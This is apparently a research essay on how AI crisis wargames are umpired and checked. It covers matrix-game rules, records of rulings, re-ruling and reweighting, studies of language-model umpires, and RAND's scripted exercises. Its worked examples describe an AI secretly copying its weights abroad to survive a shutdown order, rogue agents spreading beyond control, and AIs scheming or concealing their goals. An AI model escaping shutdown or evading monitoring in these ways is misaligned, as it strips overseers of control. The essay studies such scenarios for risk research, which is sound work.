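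Assumptions that the whole room shares are harder to deal with, for the same reason that a panel of like-minded umpires looks more reliable than it is. Mouat warns of "stupid crowds" whose members think alike, and says that a crowd needs diversity of thought. His rules make the problem worse in one respect, because a sensible argument that nobody challenges succeeds automatically. Suppose the AI's player claims that the system breaks into a bank to pay for its computers. One sceptic with no good counter-argument might still force a roll with a 58% chance of success. If everybody in the room takes superhuman hacking for granted, nobody objects and the chance is 100%. The organisers can guard against this by assigning one person to object to every important claim about the AI, or by requiring a roll for such claims whether or not anyone objects.

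The players' assumptions may come from the designers, since the briefings supply much of what players argue from. Rocky Mountain Navy's *Entering the matrix doesn't mean exiting from #wargames* (2019), a hobbyist's blog post, makes this complaint about the matrix game *Bear Rising*, whose designers seemed to the blogger so biased that he doubted its underlying assumptions. In *Kazhdyy Gorod*, an introductory game, players can offer a "reasonable assumption" as a reason straight away, whereas Mouat's guide requires them to argue for it successfully first. The difference is slight when the assumption concerns police facing unarmed protesters, but if it is that a superhuman AI can read its operators' messages, the stricter rule gives somebody a chance to object.

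### Secret moves and Sepinsky's limits

Matrix games depend on opponents hearing an argument and answering it, which they can't do when the action is secret, as when an AI copies itself to rented computers. *Kazhdyy Gorod* lets a player give a secret argument to the facilitator, who judges it alone. It warns that such arguments depend on the facilitator instead of the group, and suggests allowing perhaps one per player per game. An AI crisis game can't easily keep to that limit, because much of it is about escape, sabotage and espionage. Without some further arrangement, scored arguments would settle the public diplomacy, but the umpire would still decide whether an escape succeeded. A few people who aren't playing could hear the secret arguments instead, with one of them arguing against.

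Jeremy Sepinsky, the CNA designer who wants experts to debate each result, gave a talk called "Leaving the Matrix Behind" at the 2022 forum that Burns and colleagues summarise. Despite the title, he recommended matrix games for small groups, for topics where nobody knows what numbers a model would need, including future technology, and for cases where "good enough" is the best anyone can get. Most AI games fit that description. He also valued the method's openness, since everyone hears the debate.

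He saw it fail in several ways. It is poorly suited to large games. Players submit moves that lack detail or don't match up with one another, and somebody has to decide which moves take priority. The summary attributes these problems mostly to players' limited knowledge, so his answer is to choose the players carefully. That is difficult in an AI game. A former minister may know how a cabinet would react to an escape but not how an AI would pay for computers, while a machine-learning researcher may have the opposite problem. If each argues only about what she knows, the other can't supply a good counter-argument.

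Sepinsky's hardest case is surveillance. Experts can argue about whether an attack destroys a group of satellites, but he doesn't know how to work out what losing the satellites does to the forces that relied on them. The same problem arises when a laboratory loses its monitoring software. The players can debate whether the AI disabled the software and roll dice to settle it, but the umpire must then decide what the staff fail to notice over the next two months, without any odds based on the players' arguments.

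### Are players better judges than umpires?

Mouat bases his case for the cards on two bodies of research. The first, for which he cites Philip Tetlock and Dan Gardner and the political scientist Rex Brynen, finds that groups forecast better than individuals if their members think independently. The second, by Kesten Green and Scott Armstrong, finds that role play predicts decisions in conflicts better than expert opinion does. As Mouat describes them, neither compares players' estimates with an umpire's in the same game, and he says that academic research on matrix games is scarce, though improving. The role-play research also concerns human decisions, so it may support asking a player how a minister would react, but how a person plays an AI is weak evidence of what an AI would do.

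Mouat writes that the predictive power of matrix games continually surprises him. The Information Professionals Association's *Wargames Evolve* quotes a more cautious view from Curry, who writes that a matrix game can't predict the future but can lay out one possible story, and that replaying it produces others.

Organisers could easily test whether players' and umpires' probability estimates differ. The umpire would write down her own probability before the players reveal their cards, and the organisers would keep both numbers. Six actors each taking one action per turn for six turns would give 36 pairs. If the differences typically vary by about 20 percentage points around their average, one game would estimate the average gap to within about 7 points either way, or somewhat less precisely if rulings within a game resemble one another.

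It is much harder to find out who is better calibrated, meaning whose 70% estimates come true about 70% of the time, because the events in the game never happen in real life. Organisers could set a matrix game in a real but obscure past crisis and compare the estimates with what followed. Like the calibration questions for an expert panel, this would test the players' judgement about ministers and cabinets but not about AI.

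## What should a record of rulings contain, and who can check it?

A full record of rulings lists each important ruling with its reasons, its stated chance and the die roll, so that people who weren't in the room can check it. An umpire can start one by writing down her own probability before the players reveal their cards. In a talk summarised by Burns and colleagues, Pete Pellegrino pointed out that experts who rule by judgement are still applying internal rules built from their own experience. Writing a reason beside each ruling records some of those rules.

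### One complete entry

In the shutdown example, the laboratory's chief executive orders every copy of the model stopped, while the AI's player has secretly told the umpire that the AI is copying itself to rented computers abroad. Suppose the organisers also fixed a table of probabilities before play. An entry for that turn might look like this (all the details are invented):

| Part of the entry | What the umpire writes |
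| --- | --- |
| Situation as she knew it | The AI has been sending its weights abroad for three weeks. An engineer noticed the traffic. Last turn the laboratory capped how much data can leave its network, but nobody specified how strict the cap is. |
| Action | The chief executive orders a full shutdown. The AI's player wants a copy to start abroad as soon as the transfer finishes. |
| Outcomes considered, with chances before the roll | No full copy got out: 40% (1–40). A full copy got out but isn't running: 25% (41–65). At least one copy is running: 35% (66–100). |
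| Roll | 58 on a hundred-sided die. A full copy got out but isn't running. |
| Reason | The cap slowed the transfer and left the AI little time to start the copy. |
| Source or assumption | The cap comes from the previous turn. Its effect is the umpire's guess, with no test or past case behind it. |
| Override | Yes. The table gives 30%, 20% and 50%, but doesn't cover data caps. |
| What she told the players | Chief executive: "All known copies have stopped. We can't account for some data that left earlier." AI's player: "A full copy is in storage abroad. Nothing is running it." President: "The cloud companies have found nothing." China and the press: nothing. |

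Under the original table, any roll above 50 meant a running copy, so the 58 would have put the AI outside the laboratory's control. The override replaced the running copy with a file that can't do anything until somebody starts it. That may have been sensible, since the table didn't cover data caps, but it changed the result, and the entry lets a reader find that out in a minute. Without it, most of the players would remember only that the shutdown worked.

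The list of outcomes matters as much as their chances, because any outcome the umpire leaves out has a chance of zero. Here she didn't consider that an employee might carry the weights out on a disk or that Chinese spies might intercept the transfer, and a critic can add either outcome to the list.

One online run of Intelligence Rising shows why the last row belongs in the record. Alphabet broke an international agreement by openly working towards human-level AI, and China attacked the company's headquarters. The player acting as China recalled that he had thought only of anonymous cyberattacks until the facilitator mentioned, in a private call, that other countries would condone military force. The facilitator's summary of the run includes the attack but omits that remark.

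### Ruling again without seeing the answer

In re-ruling, a second umpire from outside the game decides the same recorded situation without seeing the first ruling. The organisers give her the situation, the action and the rules of the game, but nothing that came later. She lists the outcomes she thinks are possible and estimates the probability of each. She then sees the original list of outcomes, without its probabilities, and estimates those too. Comparing the lists can show whether the two umpires disagree about what could happen, and comparing their probabilities for the original list can show whether they disagree about how likely each outcome was.

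Having outsiders check rulings takes much less time than playing more games. An outsider who spends three minutes on each of 30 rulings finishes in an hour and a half, so four outsiders need six hours in total. Comparing two umpires by how their games end can take hundreds of hours of play.

Analysts should check whether the original umpire's differences from the outsiders follow a pattern, as well as how large they are. If she is 20 points above them on some rulings and 20 points below on others, with no pattern, her rulings are noisy but don't consistently favour one side. If she is 15 points above them on every ruling about what the AI can do, but level with them on companies and governments, she has a view of AI that other umpires may not share. The outsiders can't prove her wrong, though, and their agreement means little if they all come from her professional network.

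The umpire also wrote the description that the outsiders read. If she wrote that the AI "patiently" sent out its weights "undetected", she has already argued that it escaped. A note-taker could write the description instead, or the outsiders could read the players' original orders. The outsiders also need the complete rules, which organisers don't always share. When somebody asked online for Intelligence Rising's rules, a team member offered the introductory slides and explained that many of the rules were still in development and known only to the developers.

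### Finding the rulings that mattered

Many rulings in a run could have gone the other way without changing the ending. Analysts can identify them by asking, for each ruling, whether the ending would have been the same if it had been reversed. In the shutdown turn, they could probably set aside the ruling on how many customers the laboratory lost, but would keep the one on whether a copy was running. The few rulings that remain deserve review by more outsiders and more of everyone's time.

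A different ruling would have led the players to act differently, and the analyst has to guess how. The earlier the ruling, the less reliable the guess. Asking the players won't help much if Downes-Martin is right that people can't tell how they would have behaved with different information. For one or two rulings, the organisers could have a group play on from each ruling with a different result.

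RAND, an American research organisation, already does a similar analysis of players. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of an exercise called Robot Insurgency, in which participants play senior American officials during a massive cyberattack. Note-takers recorded the discussion, and analysts who had watched it then searched the notes for the judgements that decisions depended on. The most important was who had launched the attack. Participants wanted to pre-empt further Chinese action, for instance around Taiwan, if China was responsible, but wanted China's help if the culprit was a rogue AI, and they didn't think they could do both. RAND's script reveals the attacker in the second turn. In a freer game, an umpire would decide when the players find out, and analysts would probably rank that ruling among the most important.

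### Recomputing the ending

A reader who disagrees with the umpire's probabilities can substitute her own and recalculate how likely a run's sequence of rulings was. If the AI succeeded at three steps to which the umpire gave 35%, 30% and 60%, the whole sequence had a 6.3% chance. A reader who would have said 70%, 50% and 60% gets 21%. Neither figure is the total chance of losing control, because a single run leaves out the other ways the game could have gone.

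With many recorded runs, she can do better. Suppose that in 20 runs the umpire gave an escaped copy a 30% chance of staying hidden. It stayed hidden in six runs, four of which ended in loss of control. Searchers found it in the other 14, one of which ended in loss of control anyway. That makes five losses in 20 runs, or 25%. A reader who thinks the chance of staying hidden was really 60% gives each run a weight:

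weight = her chance of what happened ÷ the umpire's chance of what happened

Each run with a hidden copy gets a weight of 0.6/0.3 = 2, and each of the others gets 0.4/0.7 = 0.57. The weights of all 20 runs add up to 20, and the weights of the five losses add up to 8.57, so her estimate of the chance of a loss is 8.57/20, or 43%. A reader who puts the chance of staying hidden at 10% gets 13%. In this method, called importance sampling, a reader who disagrees with several rulings in a run multiplies their ratios together to get the run's weight.

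Reweighting the runs works badly when the reader's probabilities are far from the umpire's. If she thinks that four events in a run were each twice as likely as the umpire did, that run gets 16 times the weight, and one or two such runs can determine her answer. She also has to assume that the players would have made the same choices in a game run on her probabilities. She can't recover outcomes the umpire gave no chance, since they never happened in any run. An umpire who announces a result without rolling should therefore still write down how likely she thought it was.

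### Studying the umpire as a player

Downes-Martin argued that umpires are the dominant players, so he proposed that analysts study them as they study the other players. At the Naval War College's 2009 nuclear game, analysts collected the teams' beliefs and intended messages but not the umpires', and he thought it would be easy to ask the umpires the same questions. Analysts would then compare the effects and messages an umpire intended with what the players understood and did, and note the risks she foresaw.

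Before an AI game begins, the umpire could write down how likely she thinks it is that the AI is misaligned, that an escaped copy survives, and that the run ends in loss of control. After each turn, she would add what she expects each player to conclude from her report and do next. If the players consistently do what she expects, she may be steering them or may just understand them well. To tell which, a second person could forecast the same moves without reading her reports. If those forecasts are just as accurate, the players would probably have acted that way whatever she had told them.

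Downes-Martin also warns that people's statements about their beliefs are unreliable, so analysts need to check an umpire's answers against her rulings. Suppose she writes that an escaped copy has a 20% chance of surviving, but the chances she gives during play multiply to 50%. Either she doesn't believe what she wrote, or she hasn't noticed what her rulings imply. The questions can also influence her. Burns and colleagues note that surveys may bias which options players consider. Similarly, an umpire asked about loss of control every half hour may begin to rule with it in mind.

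### What organisers publish now

None of the main organisers of AI wargames appears to publish entries like the one above. The Intelligence Rising team encouraged facilitators to fill in a documentation form after each game, and facilitators did so for 17 of 43 games. The form covers the narrative, the ranking of themes, the group of players, and any changes to the format before or during play. Gruetzemacher and colleagues don't mention a space on the form for chances or die rolls. Facilitators could read one another's forms but rarely did.

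The facilitator's account of the run with the attack on Alphabet goes a little further. He reports that a ten-sided die decided whether China's advanced AI was safe, but not what number it needed. He also admits that he should have rolled dice to decide whether Alphabet could keep its project secret, but says the move caught him off guard. An analyst needs to know this because it identifies a ruling made without a dice roll.

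The AI Futures Project publishes the number of its runs and how they tend to end, but no log of its umpires' die rolls seems to be public. Players' accounts add a few details. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes the roll that set his AI's values. Another player concluded that an AI can take over by persuasion early in the game, but added that real AIs might be less persuasive than those in the exercises. A record of rulings could show whether the persuasion worked because the other players gave in or because the umpire ruled that it did.

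RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* reports hundreds of simulations. RAND publishes reports on individual scenarios, including the one on Robot Insurgency and *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), which covers Two Moonshots. These exercises contain few rulings because the script supplies the events. But an expert briefs the players and answers their questions about the crisis, and any answer that goes beyond the script is a small ruling. A footnote in Smith and colleagues' report mentions small changes to the scenario and the courses of action between runs but doesn't list them, and anyone comparing the four runs would want that list.

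A summary of outcomes can't replace a record of rulings. *AGI animals wargame* describes a game that 19 leaders of the animal movement played in Warsaw in September 2025, and reports that great-power moves and food shortages repeatedly overrode their campaigns. To judge that finding, a reader has to know who decided that the shortages would happen and that they would override the campaigns.

### Time, candour and secrecy

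If each full entry takes four minutes, recording the thirteen questions of the shutdown turn would take 52 minutes, but a round lasts 30. The umpire can instead write one line per ruling with the question, the chances and the roll. At 20 seconds each, that takes a little over four minutes. For the two or three rulings that look most important, she also writes a reason before rolling, and a note-taker fills in the rest. Large military games leave even less time. In the Naval War College game, umpires turned 683 orders per move into 214 items of feedback. If a move lasted two hours and sorting took a third of the time, they would have had about 22 seconds for each item.

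Software can keep part of the record. The College passes orders and results through an email-like tool, and the online version of Intelligence Rising uses Google Slides and Discord, a chat service. Written orders and replies are therefore saved already, but a remark in a voice call is lost unless somebody records it.

The umpire's reasons are the least trustworthy part of an entry. Downes-Martin quotes research finding that people "are not aware of the reasons that move them", so an umpire may sincerely write down a reason that had no effect on her ruling. Writing the reason before the roll at least stops her from fitting it to the result. Analysts can also check whether she applies it consistently. For example, if a data cap lowered the AI's chances at one laboratory, a similar cap should lower them at a rival.

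An umpire who expects critics to read her rulings may also choose ones that are easy to defend. She might give an event a 50% chance because that number is hard to attack, or avoid any event without a precedent, which would make a game about superhuman AI dull and misleading. If her likely readers are very worried about AI, letting the AI escape may be the safest ruling for her. Organisers can leave her name off the published record, but Intelligence Rising had only three facilitators in the period that the paper covers, so readers might guess who she is.

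Many discussions follow the Chatham House rule, which lets participants repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. One player who wrote about an AI Futures exercise withheld both the role and the other players' names for this reason. Record keepers can follow the rule by naming roles instead of people, although that may not be enough if everyone knows which former official played the president. Records of classified games are harder to share. Burns and colleagues expect much of the data from games on deterrence to stay secret for a long time, but want it archived for future researchers. Pauly could study nuclear games from the Cold War because somebody had kept the papers. In the meantime, people with security clearance could rule on the same situations again and publish only how far they disagreed.

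Some details are too dangerous to publish even in an open game. If a player acting as an AI works out a plausible way past a laboratory's monitoring, the entry for that ruling also serves as instructions. The organisers can publish the chance of success and the dice roll, and show the method only to a few trusted outsiders, who make their own ruling from the full entry. Everyone else then has to trust the umpire's reason, and the game's ending is likely to depend on a ruling about how an AI escapes.

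## Can a language model be a neutral umpire?

Asking outside experts to rule again on a recorded escape takes hours of their time. A language model, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT, can rule on the same escape a hundred times in an afternoon, with no memory of its earlier rulings unless the organisers show them to it. Some organisers already use models as umpires during play. There is little evidence on how well models umpire, and most of it comes from two papers published in 2026.

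### How a model runs a turn

A program sends the model a prompt containing the scenario, the story so far, the players' written moves and instructions on how to rule. The model writes what happens next. The program adds that text to the story, and the players read it before their next move.

*Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (Hogan and Brennen, 2024) describes Snow Globe, an open-source program from In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves American intelligence agencies. The program's umpire, a language model called "control", collects every player's plan and then receives this instruction: "Weave these plans into a cohesive narrative of what happens in the next month." The instruction doesn't ask for odds or a die roll. If one player orders a shutdown while another player's AI is copying itself abroad, the model decides the outcome as it writes the story. The program randomises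 the model's output, so another run might end differently, but nobody in the game knows whether the escape had a 20% or a 90% chance of succeeding.

Events that no player planned also matter in a crisis, and Hogan and Brennen get the model to supply them by adding "Include unexpected consequences" to the prompt. This instruction might produce a riot in a political crisis game, or turn a clean shutdown into an escape in an AI game, even if the designer had no opinion about escapes. The most common faults in the model's rulings are that it repeats itself from turn to turn or invents plans that the players never made. The second fault resembles what happened in the nuclear game, when the control team carried out a Soviet contingency order without asking the players.

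In *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System*, a December 2025 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues describe the work of Snow Globe's umpire as "hallucination with purpose". Hallucination usually means that a model produces something plausible but false. They report on an April 2025 game in which six people worked with AI assistants. Most of their findings concern the assistants, and they report no test of the umpire's rulings.

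Contrary Research's *Contrary Sim* puts a model in charge of a game based on AI 2027. Five teams play the US government, China, two American AI companies and a coalition of Europe and its allies. In each of six rounds, every team secretly submits one to three actions in ordinary language. The model resolves all the actions together, describes the new state of the world, and updates four private scores for each team. Luck probably affects the results, although the rules describe the game as having "no dice" and "no luck", because most models give somewhat different answers to the same prompt. The players cannot see how much luck there was.

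The US Army War College gives the model a smaller role. War Room (2025), the college's online journal, describes a three-day game about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in which a model compared the two sides' plans, recommended an outcome and drafted reports. Faculty decided the major battles and corrected the model's errors. They gave the model no criteria for judging the plans, so it produced its own, including how well each side balanced risk against decisiveness and worked with allies. The faculty thought these criteria matched their curriculum, but a team whose plan was strong in other ways could have lost because of criteria the faculty hadn't chosen.

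In all these games a model umpires rather than plays. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), by contrast, compared simulated players with human experts. An article in War on the Rocks objects that models playing wargames provide data about models, not people. That objection is weaker when people play and a model umpires, because people still make the decisions, although in a world the model describes.

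### How consistent are its rulings?

Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 100 works on AI in wargames from 2020 to 2025 in *Shall We Play a Game?*. They sort games by how much freedom the players have and, separately, by how much the umpire has. Few researchers had studied games in which players may attempt anything and the umpire may respond with anything, which is the combination AI crisis games need. They warn that when players and umpire both have a lot of freedom, an AI umpire can introduce bias, inconsistency or unwarranted escalation, and that the risk grows if AI also plays. They found no standard way to evaluate models over a long game.

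Epstein (2026) has since measured consistency directly in *Thumb on the scale*, using 378 player actions from nine runs of an exercise about the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The players followed a fixed script. For each action, the script gave the player's estimate of its chance of success, with reasons for and against, and the umpire turned these into a target for a 20-sided die. Epstein kept the actions and die rolls the same and changed only the umpire.

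In one example, a player claims a 60% chance and the die shows 10. The exercise's rules require a 7 or more, a 70% chance, so the action succeeds. When Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro ruled freely, it required a 12 or more, a 45% chance, so the same action failed.

Epstein tested Gemini and Anthropic's Opus 5 under semi-rigid adjudication, where the model could adjust the rulebook's number, and free adjudication, where it set the number itself. He had each model rule on everything again.

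| Share of outcomes that changed on the same die rolls | Semi-rigid | Free |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opus 5 rules again | 2.9% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro rules again | 6.1% | 13.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro replaces Opus 5 | 7.7% | 17.5% |

When two rulings are applied to the same roll, their outcomes differ only if the roll falls between their two targets, so the share of changed outcomes is roughly the average gap between the chances they gave. By this estimate, the odds given by a freely ruling model shifted by about 15 percentage points from one run to the next, roughly what one extra argument is worth in a matrix game. Switching to another company's model added only about 3 points to this variation, and nine games are too few to confirm that increase.

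A panel of four models changed 40 outcomes compared with the rulebook, but the total number of successes rose only from 271 to 279 because most of the changes cancelled out. Someone who checked the umpire only by counting successes would have missed most of them.

The changes affected some of the exercise's conclusions. One published finding was that the next generation of AI agents takes up its predecessors' work. This happened in six of nine games under the rulebook and in all nine under the panel, and it depended on 15 of the 378 rulings. Rerunning the same model also changed the count. Another finding, that the players adopt a condition on releasing future agents, depended on 190 rulings. It held in all nine games in every umpire's first run and in eight in one repeat. This supports the earlier advice to identify the rulings that an ending depends on and review those most carefully.

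A panel of models may be less useful for finding doubtful rulings. Epstein allowed the four models to answer "not sure", but none did in 1,511 rulings. The panel's rulings also did not depart from the rulebook more often when its members disagreed more.

Epstein had no human umpires rule on the same actions, so his results don't show whether people would be more consistent, or which rulings were right. His paper has not gone through peer review, and he founded the consultancy that runs the exercise and could profit from wider use of these methods. The players followed a fixed script, so nobody reacted to a changed ruling as players in a real game would.

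### Do fluent players get better rulings?

*Assessing Rule Adherence of LLM Adjudicators in Call of Cthulhu TRPG* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 models on cases from a role-playing game, each with a human-checked answer. The models had to decide whether an action needed a die roll or succeeded automatically. The umpire in the AI Futures exercise makes the same decision whenever she judges whether an outcome is uncertain.

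The researchers had three models write 5,376 test cases, and experienced players and game masters reviewed the cases and answers. Each situation had four versions in which the player attempted the same thing but described it differently.

| How the player describes the action | Example | Average error rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plainly | "I try to climb the wall" | 3.6% |
| Playing down the risk | "I quickly hop over the wall and succeed" | 6.8% |
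| Claiming expertise | "As an expert, I easily scale the surface" | 9.6% |
| With a plausible but irrelevant reason | "Since the bricks have rough edges, I can climb up without difficulty" | 17.1% |

The models made these errors despite being prompted to rule strictly on the facts of the scenario. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did worst with irrelevant reasons, getting 43% of those cases wrong. Nearly all the errors favoured the player. On average, the models waived 9.3% of the rolls the rules required, but imposed an unnecessary roll in fewer than one case in a thousand.

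In an AI game, this bias would help whoever writes the most convincing move. The AI's player might write, "Because the cloud company checks its machines only once a week, the copy finishes moving before anyone looks." If the move is secret, no other player can object. The bias doesn't always favour the AI, because the laboratory's chief executive could also gain by writing that a cut cable makes escape impossible. A note-taker could rewrite every move in plain words before the model receives it, but would have to decide which of the player's reasons to leave out.

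The best available figure for agreement with human experts, about 96%, comes from the plain version. The cases were easy because Chen and colleagues kept only situations where the human reviewers agreed. They also left out persuasion and other social skills because game masters differ too much on them, which excludes rulings such as whether an AI can persuade a minister to delay a shutdown. They did not test whether the same phrases would sway human umpires, who may be no better at resisting a confident expert.

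### What organisers gain

Averaging repeated rulings makes the noise in a model's odds manageable. If the odds typically differ by 15 points between two rulings on the same action, the averages of two sets of 25 rulings would typically differ by about 3 points. Repetition is harder for a human umpire. At three minutes per action, she would need about 19 hours to go through Epstein's 378 actions once, and on a second pass she would remember some of her earlier answers.

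Organisers can also publish the whole prompt. A critic who thinks that "Include unexpected consequences" makes disasters too common can delete those words, run the same turns again and compare the number of disasters. Critics can't test a human umpire this way, because they can't remove one of her beliefs and have her rule again.

Comparing several models is also inexpensive, and it can show that a ruling depends on which model the organisers chose. Agreement between models is weaker evidence, because companies train them on much of the same text and their errors may be correlated, like those of umpires from one professional network.

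The safest way to use these advantages is probably to separate the parts of a ruling. The model lists the possible outcomes and assigns each a probability, the program records the list and rolls a die, and the model writes the story only after the roll. Unlike Snow Globe's single instruction, this leaves a record that others can check. The organisers still need to check the story, since its wording can steer the players just as a human umpire's report can.

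### Where a model's bias could come from

Human umpires bring opinions about AI risk to the game, and a model may have similar leanings from its training. Its training text probably includes stories about rebellious machines and years of argument about whether AI will kill everyone. A recent model's training text may also include AI 2027, which could bias its rulings in an AI 2027 game towards the published plot. Its developer then trains it further, including on how to answer questions about AI safety. Nobody seems to have measured how all this training affects rulings in an AI wargame.

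Models show other leanings that could affect a ruling. Brennan and colleagues found that Mistral 7B, a small model, often drifted towards diplomacy even when assigned a different character, while the larger GPT-3.5 did so less. Matlin and colleagues cite research in which models tended to escalate diplomatic and military crises. An organiser who changes models could therefore unintentionally make the game calmer or more violent. Asking the model for its reasons may not expose the cause, because Matlin and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what produced its answer.

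The prompt's author can steer the model more directly. *Contrary Sim* tells players that aggressive moves create backlash and that cooperation creates vulnerability. If the model's instructions include the same principle, no treaty in the game can be entirely safe. The briefing also says that people will discover in late 2027 that the most advanced AI is scheming against its creators, so a run that ends with a scheming AI would be weak evidence that scheming is likely.

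The model behind an umpire may change even if the prompt stays the same. In Chen and colleagues' test, GPT-5 made errors in 14% of cases, GPT-5.4 in 18% and GPT-5.5 in 7%, so an organiser who moved to each new version would have had a more lenient umpire and then a much stricter one. Epstein used a preview version of Gemini that Google could change at any time. He did not record the exact versions or randomness settings of his models, and acknowledges that an exact rerun may be impossible. He wants organisers to publish these details, along with the share of rulings that change when repeated and the number of rulings behind each conclusion. At the War College, instructors often used their own subscriptions to ChatGPT, Claude or Grok, so different classes may have had different umpires.

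The hardest objection is specific to AI games, where a model may have to rule on what a system like itself would do, such as whether an AI would resist a shutdown. The model's training shapes its answer, and a company has commercial reasons to train its models to sound safe. This weakens any argument that a model is better informed than a human about how an AI would behave. If an organiser worries that an advanced AI would conceal its goals, another AI's assurance that it wouldn't should not settle the question.

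A model could also have a conflict of interest when ruling between companies. *Contrary Sim* bases one of its companies on OpenAI and another on Anthropic, so a model from either firm would be ruling on a fictional version of its maker. Chen and colleagues offer slight reassurance, since they found that models were no easier to fool with text from their own model family, after adjusting for differences in the strength of the texts and models. But that test concerned writing style, and a model might still favour its maker when ruling on whose laboratory loses control.

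### Why consistent rulings can still be biased

Repeating a ruling reduces random error but doesn't remove errors the model makes every time, just as adding like-minded umpires to a panel doesn't remove the errors they share. Many models also have a setting that controls randomness. Lowering it makes the model give its most likely answer more often, whether or not that answer is good.

Epstein's more consistent method had a weakness of this kind. The rulebook took its starting number from the player's own claim, so a player who claimed 90% instead of 60% began with a 30-point advantage. Gemini kept the rulebook's number in 93% of its semi-rigid rulings. If a player had boasted, Gemini would probably have carried most of that boast into its ruling, and done so reliably. Ruling freely, both models followed the players' claims much less closely but were also less consistent. (Copying the rulebook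 doesn't fully explain consistency, because Opus kept the number in only 16% of its semi-rigid rulings and was still the steadier of the two.)

### A test that changes one sentence

Hogan and Brennen ran a small experiment that organisers could adapt. Two simulated leaders disputed a province, and one sentence told each leader either to avoid war at all costs or to accept war if necessary. Armed conflict broke out in 1 of 20 games between two doves, 4 of 20 between a dove and a hawk, and 14 of 20 between two hawks. The difference between one and four could easily be chance, but the rise to 14 is too large for that. They changed the players' instructions and left the umpire's alone. To test the umpire, the organisers would do the reverse:

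1. They choose 40 recorded situations. Half depend on what an AI can or would do, such as whether it resists a shutdown. The other half concern ordinary matters, such as whether a parliament passes a budget.
2. They fix the list of possible outcomes for each situation, so that the model only has to give their chances.
3. They write four prompts that are identical except for one sentence. In one version it says that the umpire believes advanced AI will probably escape human control, and in another that the umpire believes this is very unlikely. The third version has no such sentence. The fourth has a sentence about something irrelevant, such as nuclear power, to check whether any added opinion changes the rulings.
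4. They run each prompt 25 times on each situation, in random order, with the same model version and settings. Each ruling starts a new session, so that earlier answers can't influence it.

This takes 4,000 rulings per model, fewer than the roughly 5,600 requests Epstein made. If the effect of the sentence varies by about 10 points from one AI situation to another, the organisers could estimate the average effect to within about 5 points either way. Adding situations would improve the precision of that estimate much more than adding repetitions.

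Suppose the results look like this (the numbers are invented):

| View stated in the prompt | Average chance given to the AI's success | Average chance on ordinary matters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Escape is likely | 62% | 51% |
| None | 58% | 50% |
| Irrelevant opinion | 57% | 50% |
| Escape is very unlikely | 41% | 49% |

One sentence in the prompt moved the AI rulings by 21 percentage points and barely changed the ordinary ones. If a takeover needs four successes at these average chances, it happens in 15% of games under the worried prompt and 3% under the sceptical one. The prompt's author therefore has about as much power over the ending as the human umpires in the earlier examples. With no opinion in the prompt, the model's rulings are much closer to those under the worried prompt than to those under the sceptical one.

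A small gap would be harder to interpret. The model might be judging each situation on its facts, or its training might have given it a leaning too strong for one sentence to change. The organisers could ask worried and sceptical people to estimate the same 20 AI situations and see whose estimates are closest to the model's, though this wouldn't show who is right.

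## If the umpire rules on little or nothing, how are the designers' assumptions tested?

Organisers who trust neither a human nor a language model to umpire can run a scripted exercise, which leaves almost nothing to rule on. The designers write the later events in advance, and every group meets the same ones whatever it did earlier, so by the usual definition the exercise isn't a wargame. In the shutdown example, the script might have a copy of the AI turn up on rented computers abroad two months later. A chief executive who ordered an immediate shutdown and one who waited would hear the same news, and nobody would have to answer the thirteen questions during play.

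### RAND's scripted exercises

RAND's "Day After" exercises on AI last two hours and have two turns. Ten to sixteen participants play the senior officials who advise the American president in a crisis, and a facilitator plays the national security adviser. In each turn they hear a briefing, discuss courses of action that their fictional staffs have prepared, and recommend what the president should do. RAND Europe, the British government's AISI and Mila, a Canadian research institute, adapted the format for Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on those sessions, in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members.

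| Exercise | First turn | Second turn |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Robot Insurgency (four runs) | A cyberattack of unknown origin hits vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. In Los Angeles, 26 people die. | A week later, officials learn that AI agents outside anyone's control did it. The agents have spread worldwide and are taking over factories. |
| Two Moonshots (six runs) | American spies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence within 12 months. | A leading American company claims to have reached it and asks the government for support. |
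| European exercises (three runs) | Criminals use FlowGPT, a model whose developer the government has funded, for large-scale cyberattacks. | A competitor offers an equally capable model that anyone can download, with few safeguards. |

The four groups in Robot Insurgency differed a lot. One consisted of 11 current or former government officials, and another of 11 analysts and one official. Yet Smith and colleagues report that every group wanted a way to shut down selected machines and infrastructure without switching off everything, and thought the United States would have to cooperate with China against a rogue AI. All four groups received nearly the same two briefings, so their agreement is easier to interpret than agreement between four freely umpired games, where the umpire might have pushed each group towards cooperating with China.

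Disagreement among participants is also easier to interpret. In Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues found that participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to slow China's progress or speed up America's. Those who worried more about AI itself were willing to give up some of the American lead for an understanding with China. All the participants had heard the same news, so the difference probably came from beliefs they brought with them.

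In Europe, participants debated whether they were facing a national crisis or a routine problem, and concluded that governments should agree on the threshold beforehand. They also thought specific, practical information for the organisations most at risk would be more useful than a broad warning to everyone.

### Findings that the designers wrote in

Some of the findings follow almost directly from the script. Many participants in Robot Insurgency thought it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively to the rogue AI because it had spread so far, but the designers had decided how far it would spread. Smith and colleagues write that they chose to "lean into the risk of the loss of control", although they say it is unclear what form such a risk would take. Participants also wanted to better understand a rogue AI's psychology, after the designers had given them an AI that didn't communicate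 and had no known motives.

The European exercises have the same problem. Officials found it hard to act against FlowGPT's developer because their government had publicly backed the company, and acting meant admitting a mistake. Knowing how ministers would reason in that position is useful, but the exercise is not evidence that they will be in it.

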